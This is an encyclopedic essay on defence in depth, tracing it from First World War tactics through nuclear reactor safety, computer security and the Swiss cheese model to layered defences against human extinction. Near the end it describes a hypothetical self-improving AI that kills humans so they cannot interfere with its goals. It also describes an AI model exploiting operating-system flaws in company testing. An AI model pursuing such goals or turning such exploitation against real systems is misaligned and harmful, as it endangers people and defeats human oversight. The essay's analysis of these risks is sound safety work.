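# Defence in depth: layered safeguards from engineering to AI and catastrophe risk

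## Layered defence in war, nuclear reactors and computer networks

Defence in depth means protecting against a harm with several layers, so that the failure of one layer does not let the harm through. A layer here is any safeguard, or group of safeguards, that could stop the harm by itself, such as a steel vessel, an emergency pump or a password check. The phrase began as a military term. Nuclear engineers adopted it in the 1950s and computer security specialists around 2000, and it now appears in research on human extinction and in the safety documents of AI companies. A few mediocre layers add up to a strong defence if their failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. But if the failures are correlated, so that the layers tend to fail in the same circumstances, adding more layers may achieve very little.

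### Giving ground

In war, defence in depth means giving ground on purpose. The defender spreads troops and strongpoints far behind the front, because an army that puts all its strength into one front line has little left once an attacker breaks through. The attacker can advance but has to fight for every kilometre. Its supply lines stretch, its units lose contact with each other, and the advance slows until a counter-attack can throw it back.

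In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, NRC historian Thomas Wellock credits the strategy to the French and German armies of the First World War. The German version, often called elastic defence, took shape in the winter of 1916–17, after Verdun and the Somme had shown how deadly massed artillery was to men packed into a forward trench. German commanders thinned out the front, where most of the shells fell, and allowed its garrison to fall back. They planned to fight the main battle deeper in, among scattered machine-gun posts, when the attackers were tired and had advanced beyond the range of their own artillery. Fresh divisions waited further back to counter-attack at that point. The French offensive of April 1917 failed against this system. By the autumn, though, the British at Ypres had learned to counter it by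 advancing a short way, stopping within range of their own artillery, and letting the German counter-attack run into its fire.

Edward Luttwak, an American strategist, applied the idea to ancient Rome in *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976). He argued that the earlier emperors came to rely on stopping invaders at the border, while their successors from the third century let invaders in and used fortified towns and strongpoints to hamper them until mobile armies arrived. Historians mainly object that nobody has shown that the Romans planned any of this. Benjamin Isaac argued in *The Limits of Empire* (1990) that many forts and roads served to move troops and control the local population, and that Rome lacked the maps and planning staff for an empire-wide scheme. Forts that lie in several lines on a modern map may therefore not have been layers of one defence.

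Engineers borrowed the phrase and changed its meaning. A forward trench has done its job if it delays the enemy and inflicts casualties, even if it falls. A safety layer in a reactor is meant to stop an accident, and the next layer is there in case it fails. Military layers are also designed to depend on each other, whereas in a reactor such dependence is a defect. A thin front line, for example, makes sense only with a reserve behind it.

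### From the fuel pellet to the evacuation plan

Military language came into reactor safety with the Manhattan Project. At Hanford in Washington State, where the wartime programme made plutonium, engineers worried about a violent release of radiation and set up "lines of defense". According to the NRC historian, these included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, backup power and a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wrote that the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if "two additional lines of defense were also breached". The NRC (2016) describes that statement as central to the practice ever since. The term "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear use at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian plants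 in a letter to Congress.

The meaning of defence in depth has never quite settled. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) reviewed six decades of NRC documents in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* and found that the documents' writers had defined the term to suit each document's purpose. The current definition, in the NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth*, calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Redundant means that more than one component or layer can do the same job. The NRC added the word "independent" between May 2009 and October 2012, according to versions of the entry from those dates, both titled *Defense-in-depth*.

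The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international safety standards, has a more exact scheme. Its classic statement is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which specialists call INSAG-10 after the advisory group that wrote it. The scheme starts with four physical layers between the radioactive material and the public. In a water-cooled reactor these are the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment, a structure built to withstand pressure. Around them INSAG-10 sets five levels of equipment and procedures. A broken coolant pipe can illustrate all five:

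1. *Preventing faults.* Designers choose the pipe's material with care and make it stronger than the expected loads require. Maintenance crews replace parts before they wear out.
2. *Catching faults early.* A crack starts anyway. Periodic inspection finds it, or instruments report a fault in the control room, and operators act before the pipe gives way.
3. *Controlling an accident that the designers foresaw.* The pipe breaks and cooling water pours out. Automatic systems shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling, without waiting for an operator, to keep the core from damage.
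4. *Managing a severe accident.* Emergency cooling fails as well and the fuel overheats. Staff now work from accident plans and use whatever the plant still has, including any source of fresh water. Their main aim is to save the containment, for example by venting it through filters before the pressure breaks it.
5. *Limiting the harm outside.* The containment leaks. Public authorities measure the radiation, tell people to shelter or leave, and control food supplies.

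Only the fifth level gives ground in the soldiers' sense.

The example also shows why INSAG-10 goes beyond physical layers. The pipe is part of the third layer. When it breaks, the fuel loses its cooling and the heat can damage both the fuel and its cladding, so a single fault endangers three of the four physical layers. Early reactor practice had only three levels of defence, ending with the emergency systems. Planners added further levels after studying severe accidents, including the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

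### What a shared cause does to the numbers

INSAG-10 calls the independence of the levels "a key element". Two identical pumps provide redundancy, but a flood in the room they share stops both, and so may a mistake by the mechanic who services both. Engineers call the failure of several layers from one shared event or weakness a common-cause failure. INSAG-10 has two main remedies. Designers put the copies in separate places with protection between them to guard against fires and floods, and use equipment of different kinds to guard against errors in design or maintenance. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship, which is safer with four engines than with one, and safer still if some run on steam and others on diesel. For a few faults, independence is not achievable. If the reactor's pressure vessel suddenly burst, no separate level could be relied on to control the accident, so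 engineers take extra precautions with the vessel itself, such as better materials, wider margins and regular inspection.

Some arithmetic shows how much rides on this. Take two layers that each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that strikes both at once. That cause occurs 1 time in 1,000 (0.001), and each layer fails for reasons of its own 9 times in 1,000 (0.009). The chance that both fail is then about

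0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or 1 time in 925. The pair fails almost eleven times as often as the first calculation promised, although nine-tenths of each layer's failures are still independent. A third layer of the same kind, open to the same shared cause, barely helps: 0.001 + 0.009³ is about 1 time in 999, where three independent layers would fail together 1 time in a million. Work on the shared cause pays better. If it accounts for a hundredth of the failures and not a tenth, two layers fail together about 1 time in 5,050.

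The shared fraction of failures is the number that engineers know least well. INSAG-10 lists common-cause effects, software reliability and safety culture among the things that are hard to measure in probability studies. Independent levels make a plant safer and its safety easier to check. With several levels, each component needs only moderate reliability and fails often enough for engineers to count the failures. If a plant depends on one or two very reliable parts, those parts may never have failed, so any estimate of their failure rate is close to a guess.

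### Fukushima and the rules since

INSAG-10 warned in 1996 that a flood could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. This happened on 11 March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the backup diesel generators started, so the layers had worked up to that point. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high came over defences that planners had based on waves of about 6 metres. It knocked out nearly all the generators, or the switchgear that distributed their power, along with many of the batteries and the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. These safeguards all stood low on the same shore, so a single flood could disable them together.

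Without power, the operators also lost lights and gauges, which crippled the fourth level, and earthquake damage to roads and communications hindered the fifth. Three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived because it stood higher and did not need seawater for cooling. It kept reactors 5 and 6 from melting down.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, concluded that the accident had "confirmed the merits" of the concept. They worked for EDF, which runs France's reactors and has an interest in that conclusion. Reactor 6 supports them, since the generator that kept working differed from the others in location and design. But the principle had been in print for fifteen years without leading anyone to move the switchgear.

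Regulators responded largely by requiring equipment that the same event would not reach. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel after a disaster disabled the installed systems, and in 2019 it made the requirement a permanent rule. Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 and the next year set stricter standards for tsunamis and loss of power, which existing plants had to meet before restarting. Under the IAEA's revised design requirements of 2016, levels of defence must be independent as far as practicable, above all where equipment has to deal with melting fuel.

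American rules are changing again under an executive order of May 2025, which requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). A new optional licensing route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. According to the NRC, it suits any type of reactor, whereas the older rules were written for water-cooled ones. Applicants must still show that their design and operating programmes provide defence in depth for a wide range of events beyond the standard "design-basis" accidents, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC had completed 5 of 27 planned rules by around May 2026, and in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) still listed rules due in October and in January 2027. The IAEA has kept its five-level scheme, which its *Assessment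 of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) uses to judge plants. Its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends INSAG-10 to small modular reactors.

### An opponent who searches

The phrase entered computer security around 2000, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) made defence in depth its strategy for protecting information on networks. The NSA reasoned that every security product has flaws that somebody will eventually find, so a defender should set up several different obstacles and spread the effort over people, technology and operations. An intruder who gets past the firewall still needs a valid login, and one with a stolen login may still set off an alarm. The glossary entry *defense-in-depth*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists the same three elements and includes "variable barriers across multiple layers" in its definition.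 Unlike the NRC's definition, it does not mention independence.

Critics in the security industry complain that the phrase "defence in depth" excuses piling up weak products. If each tool is only one layer among many, nobody has to show that any one tool works, and every purchase looks like an improvement. In *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, a 2026 essay that mostly defends layering, the consultancy TrustedSec describes how such buying leaves networks with fifteen years of overlapping products, forgotten exceptions and half-finished installations, and with controls that block intruders in one part of a network but only record them in another.

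Defenders of layered security reply that this is a sound idea badly practised, and TrustedSec proposes a way for a company to check its own practice. It suggests tracing each serious attack the company has stopped back to the control that stopped it. If nearly all of them lead to a single product, the company depends on that product more than it realised, however many others it pays for. INSAG-10 guards against the same temptation in reactors. It does not let an operator justify running a plant with one element of the defence missing by pointing to the others, or use emergency plans to excuse poor design. Reactor operators answer to an inspector on such points, unlike most buyers of security software.

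Even well-separated layers in a computer network can face an intruder who looks for the spot where several of them are weak together. The figure of 1 in 10,000 assumed that circumstances arise by chance, as when a pipe cracks while the emergency pump happens to be under repair, but an intruder chooses the circumstances. The intruder can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeded.

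*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of an AI model at Anthropic, the company that built it. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, and used it to take complete control of a machine. FreeBSD has protections that normally make such a flaw hard to use, but none of them happened to apply to that stretch of code, so how well they work on average made no difference.

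Human reviewers can share a blind spot too. TrustedSec describes how Adam Kues, a security researcher, used AI agents to find a way for an anonymous visitor to take over a standard installation of WordPress, the software behind some half a billion websites. People had been examining that code for more than twenty years. TrustedSec's explanation is that reviewers focus on the parts they already expect to be interesting. If so, the code had fewer independent checks than its thousands of readers would suggest.

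Many computer safeguards only slow intruders down by making their work tedious, as defence in depth does in war. In 2026 security specialists began asking how much such safeguards are worth when software can do the tedious work. Carlini and colleagues expect safeguards that rely mainly on friction to become "considerably weaker" against attackers with AI, while hard barriers remain important. In their own tests on Linux, another operating system, the model found several flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them, which the testers credit to Linux's defence in depth. When it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine, it gained full control nearly a dozen times by chaining together two, three or four flaws.

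The line between friction and a hard obstacle is blurry. Carlini and colleagues count hiding the location of the operating system's core in memory as a hard obstacle, but the model got round it by finding a second flaw that revealed the location. An obstacle is hard in this sense if an intruder needs another flaw, and not just patience, to get past it. A tireless search may find that flaw too. The Linux result also describes one model in April 2026, and its record of which attacks failed is the part most likely to go out of date.

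TrustedSec is more confident about obstacles that give attackers nothing to search for. A persuasive fake email cannot make a hardware login key release a credential, and repeated attempts cannot create a route to a machine that the network does not connect. By contrast, OODA Loop's *Claude Mythos Shows Why Technological Advancement Outpaces Risk Mitigation* warns that layers that depend on recognising known attacks risk becoming obsolete as AI produces new ones.

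Government agencies have so far advised more layering. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, April 2026 guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends defence in depth, with measures such as dividing a network into segments, to keep a breach from progressing. The guidance does not establish how much time defenders still gain from a layer that slows an attacker. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, a conference paper on guarding nuclear sites, argues that layers such as fences and locks are not independent, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and all need somebody to respond. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends real-time monitoring alongside overlapping layers, because AI-assisted attacks can run through their stages faster than human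 intruders do.

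## The Swiss cheese model and the dispute over redundancy

Reactor engineers treat a shared cause of failure as a defect that careful design can mostly remove. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the Three Mile Island accident, thought that in some technologies nobody could remove it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small failures can combine in ways that no designer or operator foresaw and defeat the safeguards together. Two features of a system make this likely.

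Perrow called the first property interactive complexity. The parts of such a system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a control-room lamp suggested that it had shut. The lamp showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Misled about the reactor's state, the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

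The second feature is tight coupling. Steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with no slack to stop or try something else, so a local failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex, but it is loosely coupled and its mistakes rarely become disasters, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected "normal" accidents in nuclear plants because they have both features. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, explains that "normal" means such accidents follow from the system's own character, however rare they are.

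On this view, an added safety device is one more part that can fail and interact with the others. The standard example is Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit. Its designers worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, they fitted metal guides there to spread the fuel out and covered them with a thin zirconium liner. In October 1966 a piece of the liner came loose and blocked the flow of sodium, which caused two fuel assemblies to partly melt.

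Perrow did not think better management could solve the problem. Complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central procedures, and no organisation can fully provide both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

### Reason's holes

James Reason, a British psychologist, studied everyday slips, such as when he spooned cat food into a teapot, before he turned to accidents. His model of accidents grew directly out of nuclear defence in depth. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes.

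The version in Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* had five planes: senior decision-makers, line managers, working conditions, the work itself, and the defences. Later versions added a path by which managers' decisions could weaken the defences even if front-line staff made no mistakes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, suggested the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s. The familiar drawing reached a wide readership through an article in the *British Medical Journal* (Reason, 2000).

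Each layer in the drawing is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment. Unlike the holes in real cheese, Reason added, these are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". They arise from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a nurse who gives the wrong drug. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures leave behind, sometimes years earlier. Examples include understaffing and alarms that staff have learned to ignore.

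Reason had earlier compared latent conditions to germs that live in a body before illness breaks out. He thought safety staff should concentrate on these conditions because they can find them in advance, whereas nobody can predict which nurse will make an error on which day. A single decision to cut training or maintenance can also be what engineers call a common cause, weakening many layers at once.

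### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987 a British car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. As it gathered speed, water flooded the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The disaster killed 193 people. Reason used it as a case study in *Human Error*, and the public inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen (1987) recorded it in enough detail to name each layer and its hole:

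- *The assistant bosun* had the job of closing the doors. He was asleep in his cabin, and the call to stations did not wake him.
- *The bosun* was the last man to leave the vehicle deck. He did not regard closing the doors, or checking that somebody was there to do it, as part of his duties.
- *The officer in charge of loading* had orders to make sure that the doors were secure. In practice officers only checked that someone was coming to close them. This one thought he saw the assistant bosun on his way, and went to his own station.
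- *The captain* could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's orders he could assume that the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.
- *A warning light on the bridge* would have shown that the doors were open, but the ship had none. One of the company's captains had asked for such lights in 1985, and managers had turned the idea down.
- *The ship's own stability* was the last layer. The crew had filled ballast tanks in the bow so that the loading ramp could reach the upper vehicle deck, and the ship sailed before they had emptied them. The bow was nearly a metre low, and the vehicle deck had no internal walls to stop water from rushing to one side.

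The crew's lapses that evening were active failures, and most of the other holes were latent conditions. A hurried timetable contributed to several of the holes. It gave the loading officer a reason to leave the deck and left the crew too little time to pump out the ballast. An internal memo had urged staff to get ships away from Zeebrugge 15 minutes early.

The crew's checks also depended on each other. The loading officer relied on the assistant bosun to turn up, and the captain took the loading officer's silence to mean that all was well. Neither of them checked the doors, so what looked like several layers failed because one man was asleep. A light wired to the doors would have worked regardless of who was asleep, and the company fitted such lights to its other ships within days of the disaster. It had missed an earlier warning in October 1983, when the assistant bosun of a sister ship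 also fell asleep and that ship left Dover with its doors open but came to no harm.

### What the drawing leaves out

Critics of the Swiss cheese model object that the drawing contains none of the detail the inquiry supplied. Larouzee and Le Coze review two decades of such complaints. Several safety researchers argued that the drawing gives investigators no method for deciding what counts as a layer or a hole in a real workplace, or for explaining why the holes lined up. Thomas Perneger, a Swiss epidemiologist, showed the drawing, without any text, to health-care safety professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice stood for a protective layer and a hole for a failure. But half wrongly thought the arrow through the holes led to an error rather than an accident, and only 30 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes.

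Other critics think the picture misleads. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, classed it in 2004 as a "complex linear" model, because its arrow suggests a straight path from cause to accident, whereas real causes feed back on each other. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies safety, warned that it encourages managers to inspect parts one by one and neglect how the whole system behaves. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, called it a new version of the domino theory of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. She also pointed out that it assumes the layers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance.

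Reason answered in a 2006 paper for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, written with Jean Pariès and Hollnagel himself. He conceded that no experiment could refute the model but said he had never meant it as a scientific theory of that kind. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it in similar terms. They argue that people from different professions can understand the drawing and use it to discuss an accident, and that it shifts their attention from the worker on the spot to senior managers. They add that the critics attack only the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore the fuller earlier versions. They also suspect some critics of wanting to make a name for themselves or sell a rival method, though Reason and Wreathall had a consultancy of their own.

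In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the Australian sociologist Hopkins (2023) gives a more exact answer to the domino charge. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the row. In Reason's model, each layer's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next layer will normally hold. If the loading officer had gone back to check the doors, the assistant bosun's sleep would only have delayed departure by a few minutes.

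The complaint about independence is harder to dismiss. Hopkins grants that layers are often not independent, but says that "this is not the fault of the model". That defence holds for Reason's writings, where latent conditions can link one failure to another. But the 2000 drawing shows no link between a hole in one layer and a hole in the next. A safety officer who had only the drawing could be falsely reassured by having four people check the *Herald*'s doors.

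### When a spare makes things worse

Reason's model suggests that another layer at least does no harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards might produce less security, and described three ways redundancy can backfire.

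An added component can itself create a common-cause failure. Sagan's example, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is adding engines to an aircraft. A spare engine can keep the plane flying, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine also fails on 10 flights in 10,000 and the plane can fly on any one engine, a plane with one engine crashes on 10 flights in 10,000, a plane with two on about 8, with three on about 12, and with four on about 16.

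The 40 per cent figure is only an illustration, but a much smaller share would still matter. At the same failure rate, a third engine makes the aircraft safer only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 failures is destructive. According to Sagan, Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The industry had considered the loss of all three impossible because each had its own pumps and fluid. Adding guards carries a similar risk, since every extra post is another chance to hire someone who secretly works for the attackers.

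Sagan called the second mechanism social shirking, in which people make less effort when they believe others will act. Mechanical spares cannot shirk in this way because they have no awareness of each other. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

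For guards, Sagan's calculation gave a single guard a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack and took 15 percentage points off every guard's chance for each one added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on that subtraction. If each new guard instead leaves the others with 85 or 95 per cent of their previous effectiveness, the outcome is very different. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds:

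| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: 85% kept | Bunn: 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data showed which column is nearest the truth. Bunn thought Sagan's column the least plausible, because experienced people all over the world use large guard forces to protect buildings. Guards may also be braver in larger groups. Some at American nuclear plants had told interviewers they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. Larger forces can also have guards work in pairs on critical tasks, and a single traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five.

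The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risk. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold might stop the first ring from sealing. Their managers at first supported a delay but, according to Sagan, changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. But the cold stiffened both rings. In its list of critical parts, NASA had stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup in 1982, though many people on the programme still treated it as one.

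The managers' testimony shows that they considered the backup when making their decision, but not that they would have insisted on a delay without it. Other accounts stress the pressure to launch, or what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which NASA gradually came to accept warning signs as routine. Sagan's smaller example is weaker. He cited research that child-proof caps on aspirin had led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles within reach, but Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 2002 that the caps had cut children's deaths from aspirin by about a third.

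Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* includes all three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. Infiltration made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. These results follow partly from the simulation's assumption that a larger force is harder to supervise and so easier to infiltrate.

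### Organisations that rarely fail

While Perrow's followers studied accidents, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have surprisingly few. From the mid-1980s they observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, several people follow each landing over different channels and keep comparing what they hear, and even a junior sailor can halt the landing. When work speeds up, authority passes from the senior officer to whoever knows the task best. Perrow had thought this mixture of strict procedure and local freedom impossible.

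According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), these researchers attribute the good record to redundancy ("multiple and independent channels" for communication and decisions), constant training, leaders who put safety first, and learning from near misses. The Berkeley group found redundancy working where staff practised together every day and had a duty to speak up, which the bosun of the *Herald* did not think he had. Its findings therefore do not show that spare people are enough on their own.

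Sagan had compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal as a test. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a series of close calls in the archives. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice a few miles from the American base at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling as a backup to the base's missile-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. If the plane had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost both at once, just as it would in a real attack.

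A clean record alone is not enough to show which school is right. Perrow's accidents are rare by definition, so decades without one are compatible with his theory, and the Berkeley group chose its organisations because their records were good. Near misses are better evidence, though an organisation that reports them honestly can look more dangerous than one that hides them. The comparison also depends on whether the successful organisations had the features that worried Perrow. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the Berkeley findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft.

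How much practice people get may also explain part of the disagreement. An aircraft carrier's crew handles many landings a day and soon learns which checks work. Guards at a nuclear plant may go a whole career without an attack, and they have far more opportunity to shirk unnoticed. Bunn proposed measuring the effect by comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. However, the guards know when a mock attack is due, so they are least likely to shirk during the test.

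## Layers against human extinction and in machine learning safety teaching

Nobody can rehearse human extinction or study a past case, so planners have to reason in advance about how the safeguards might fail. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes doing this with three layers: prevention, response and resilience. The paper sorts dangers by how people might stop them, not by physical cause. A natural pandemic and an engineered one can spread in the same way, for example, but different policies would prevent them.

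### Three layers and the ways past them

Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think ordinary life already provides some of each. People tend to give up activities that visibly harm them, and they often cooperate against a danger once they recognise it. They also live spread across the planet, some with several years of stored food.

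The boundaries are loose. Preparing for an epidemic years ahead can count as response, because its purpose is to limit the damage after an outbreak. Each layer comes with its own classification, according to how a danger might get past it:

| Stage (layer) | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (prevention) | Natural | Starts outside human control, like an asteroid |
| | Unseen | A few people cause it, unaware of the danger |
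| | Accident | A few people cause it unintentionally, though they knew it could happen |
| | Malicious | A few people cause harm on purpose |
| | Latent | Many people cause it unawares, as with asbestos |
| | Commons | Many people cause it knowingly, because they fail to coordinate |
| | Conflict | Many people harm others on purpose, as in war |
| Scaling (response) | Large | The damage is already global when people can first respond |
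| | Leverage | The damage grows in a few big jumps |
| | Cascading | The damage grows in many smaller steps |
| Endgame (resilience) | Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere that people could live |
| | Vector | People carry it everywhere they go |
| | Agency | Someone or something sets out to reach everybody |
| | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people |
| | Capability | Society permanently loses an ability it needs to survive |

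The line between "a few" and "many" people is somewhere around one hundred thousand to one million, so a company or a military unit counts as a few.

Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus. Its origin is malicious, so prevention means combating extremism and restricting access to dangerous information. The virus then passes from person to person, which makes it a cascading risk and gives health authorities a chance to respond. If cases double every week, a month's delay in responding leaves about sixteen times as many. A virus with a long incubation period is especially dangerous because it can spread widely before anyone notices. In the endgame it is a vector risk. To kill everyone directly, it would have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a sealed shelter. Self-sufficient refuges would therefore add resilience, although Nick Beckstead, whom the paper cites,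 argued that they would add little because such isolated groups already exist.

The AI example is more speculative. In it, a machine learning system improves itself much faster than anyone foresaw and becomes an agent that kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class the scaling as leverage if a single algorithmic advance sets it off, but say it could also be a rapid cascade. The endgame is an agency risk, which is harder to survive than a virus because an agent can predict where people will hide and act on that prediction.

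They called the origin of this risk "unseen" because nobody then knew of a machine learning algorithm that could behave that way. The label fits less well in 2026. Under their definitions, a risk can be unseen even if outsiders have warned about it, as long as the people doing the work are largely unaware of it. But the leading AI companies now discuss loss of control openly and test their models for signs of it. "Accident" now fits most versions of the story better, since it covers harm that people foresaw as a possibility and partly understood. A sudden ability that no developer predicted could still be an unseen risk.

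Reclassifying an unseen risk as an accident risk changes the recommended safeguards. Against unseen risks, the paper recommends general caution and regular searches for new dangers. For accidents, it adds fail-safe designs, operating routines for known scenarios, insurance that makes developers bear the expected cost, and sometimes switching to a safer technology.

### Multiplying the chances

The framework also gives a formula for the probability *p* that a particular danger causes extinction within some period, say by 2100. Let *c* be the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened, and *e* the chance that everyone dies, given that it has become global. Extinction requires all three steps, so by the ordinary rule for a chain of events

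*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

This is true whether or not the layers fail independently, because *g* is the failure rate of response in cases where prevention has already failed. It therefore includes any correlation between the two. But *g* is hard to estimate. Exercises held in calm times will give too low a figure if whatever defeated prevention also hampers the response.

If *c* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02, then *p* is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, but equal absolute cuts have very different effects. Cutting *c* by 0.05 halves *p*, while cutting *g* by 0.05 lowers *p* by only one-tenth, to 0.0009. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money they have.

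The paper's case for spending on all three layers rests on diminishing returns. The cheapest improvements to a layer come first, so each further halving tends to cost more. Suppose the first halving of *c* costs 1 billion dollars, the second 2 billion, the third 4 billion and the fourth 8 billion, while the first halving of *g* or of *e* costs 3 billion. With a budget of 3 billion, the best plan is to spend it all on halving *c* twice, which cuts *p* to a quarter. With 9 billion, halving *c* twice and *g* and *e* once each cuts *p* to a sixteenth, whereas spending on prevention alone would buy only three halvings and cut *p* to an eighth. The paper therefore recommends defence in depth only for budgets that are large relative to the problem, since a small budget may run out before the second-best layer becomes worth buying.

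A large asteroid is an exception even for a generous budget. Any catastrophe it causes will almost certainly be global, so *g* is close to 1, and nobody knows a practical way to reduce it to a half. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers *c*, and to securing food supplies for the dark years after an impact, which lowers *e*.

The same reasoning may apply to AI, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. If a hostile and very capable AI agent would almost certainly defeat both response and resilience, *g* and *e* are near 1 and most of the budget should go to prevention. Someone who thinks people could contain such an agent early, or survive it, has reason to spread the budget more widely.

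### Weakening all the layers at once

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for events that don't directly threaten human extinction but weaken several layers of defence. A regional war, even if it doesn't spread, can damage the international cooperation that prevention and response both depend on. Slower changes can do similar harm. For instance, as countries specialise and rely more on each other's goods, fewer places could feed and supply themselves after a global collapse.

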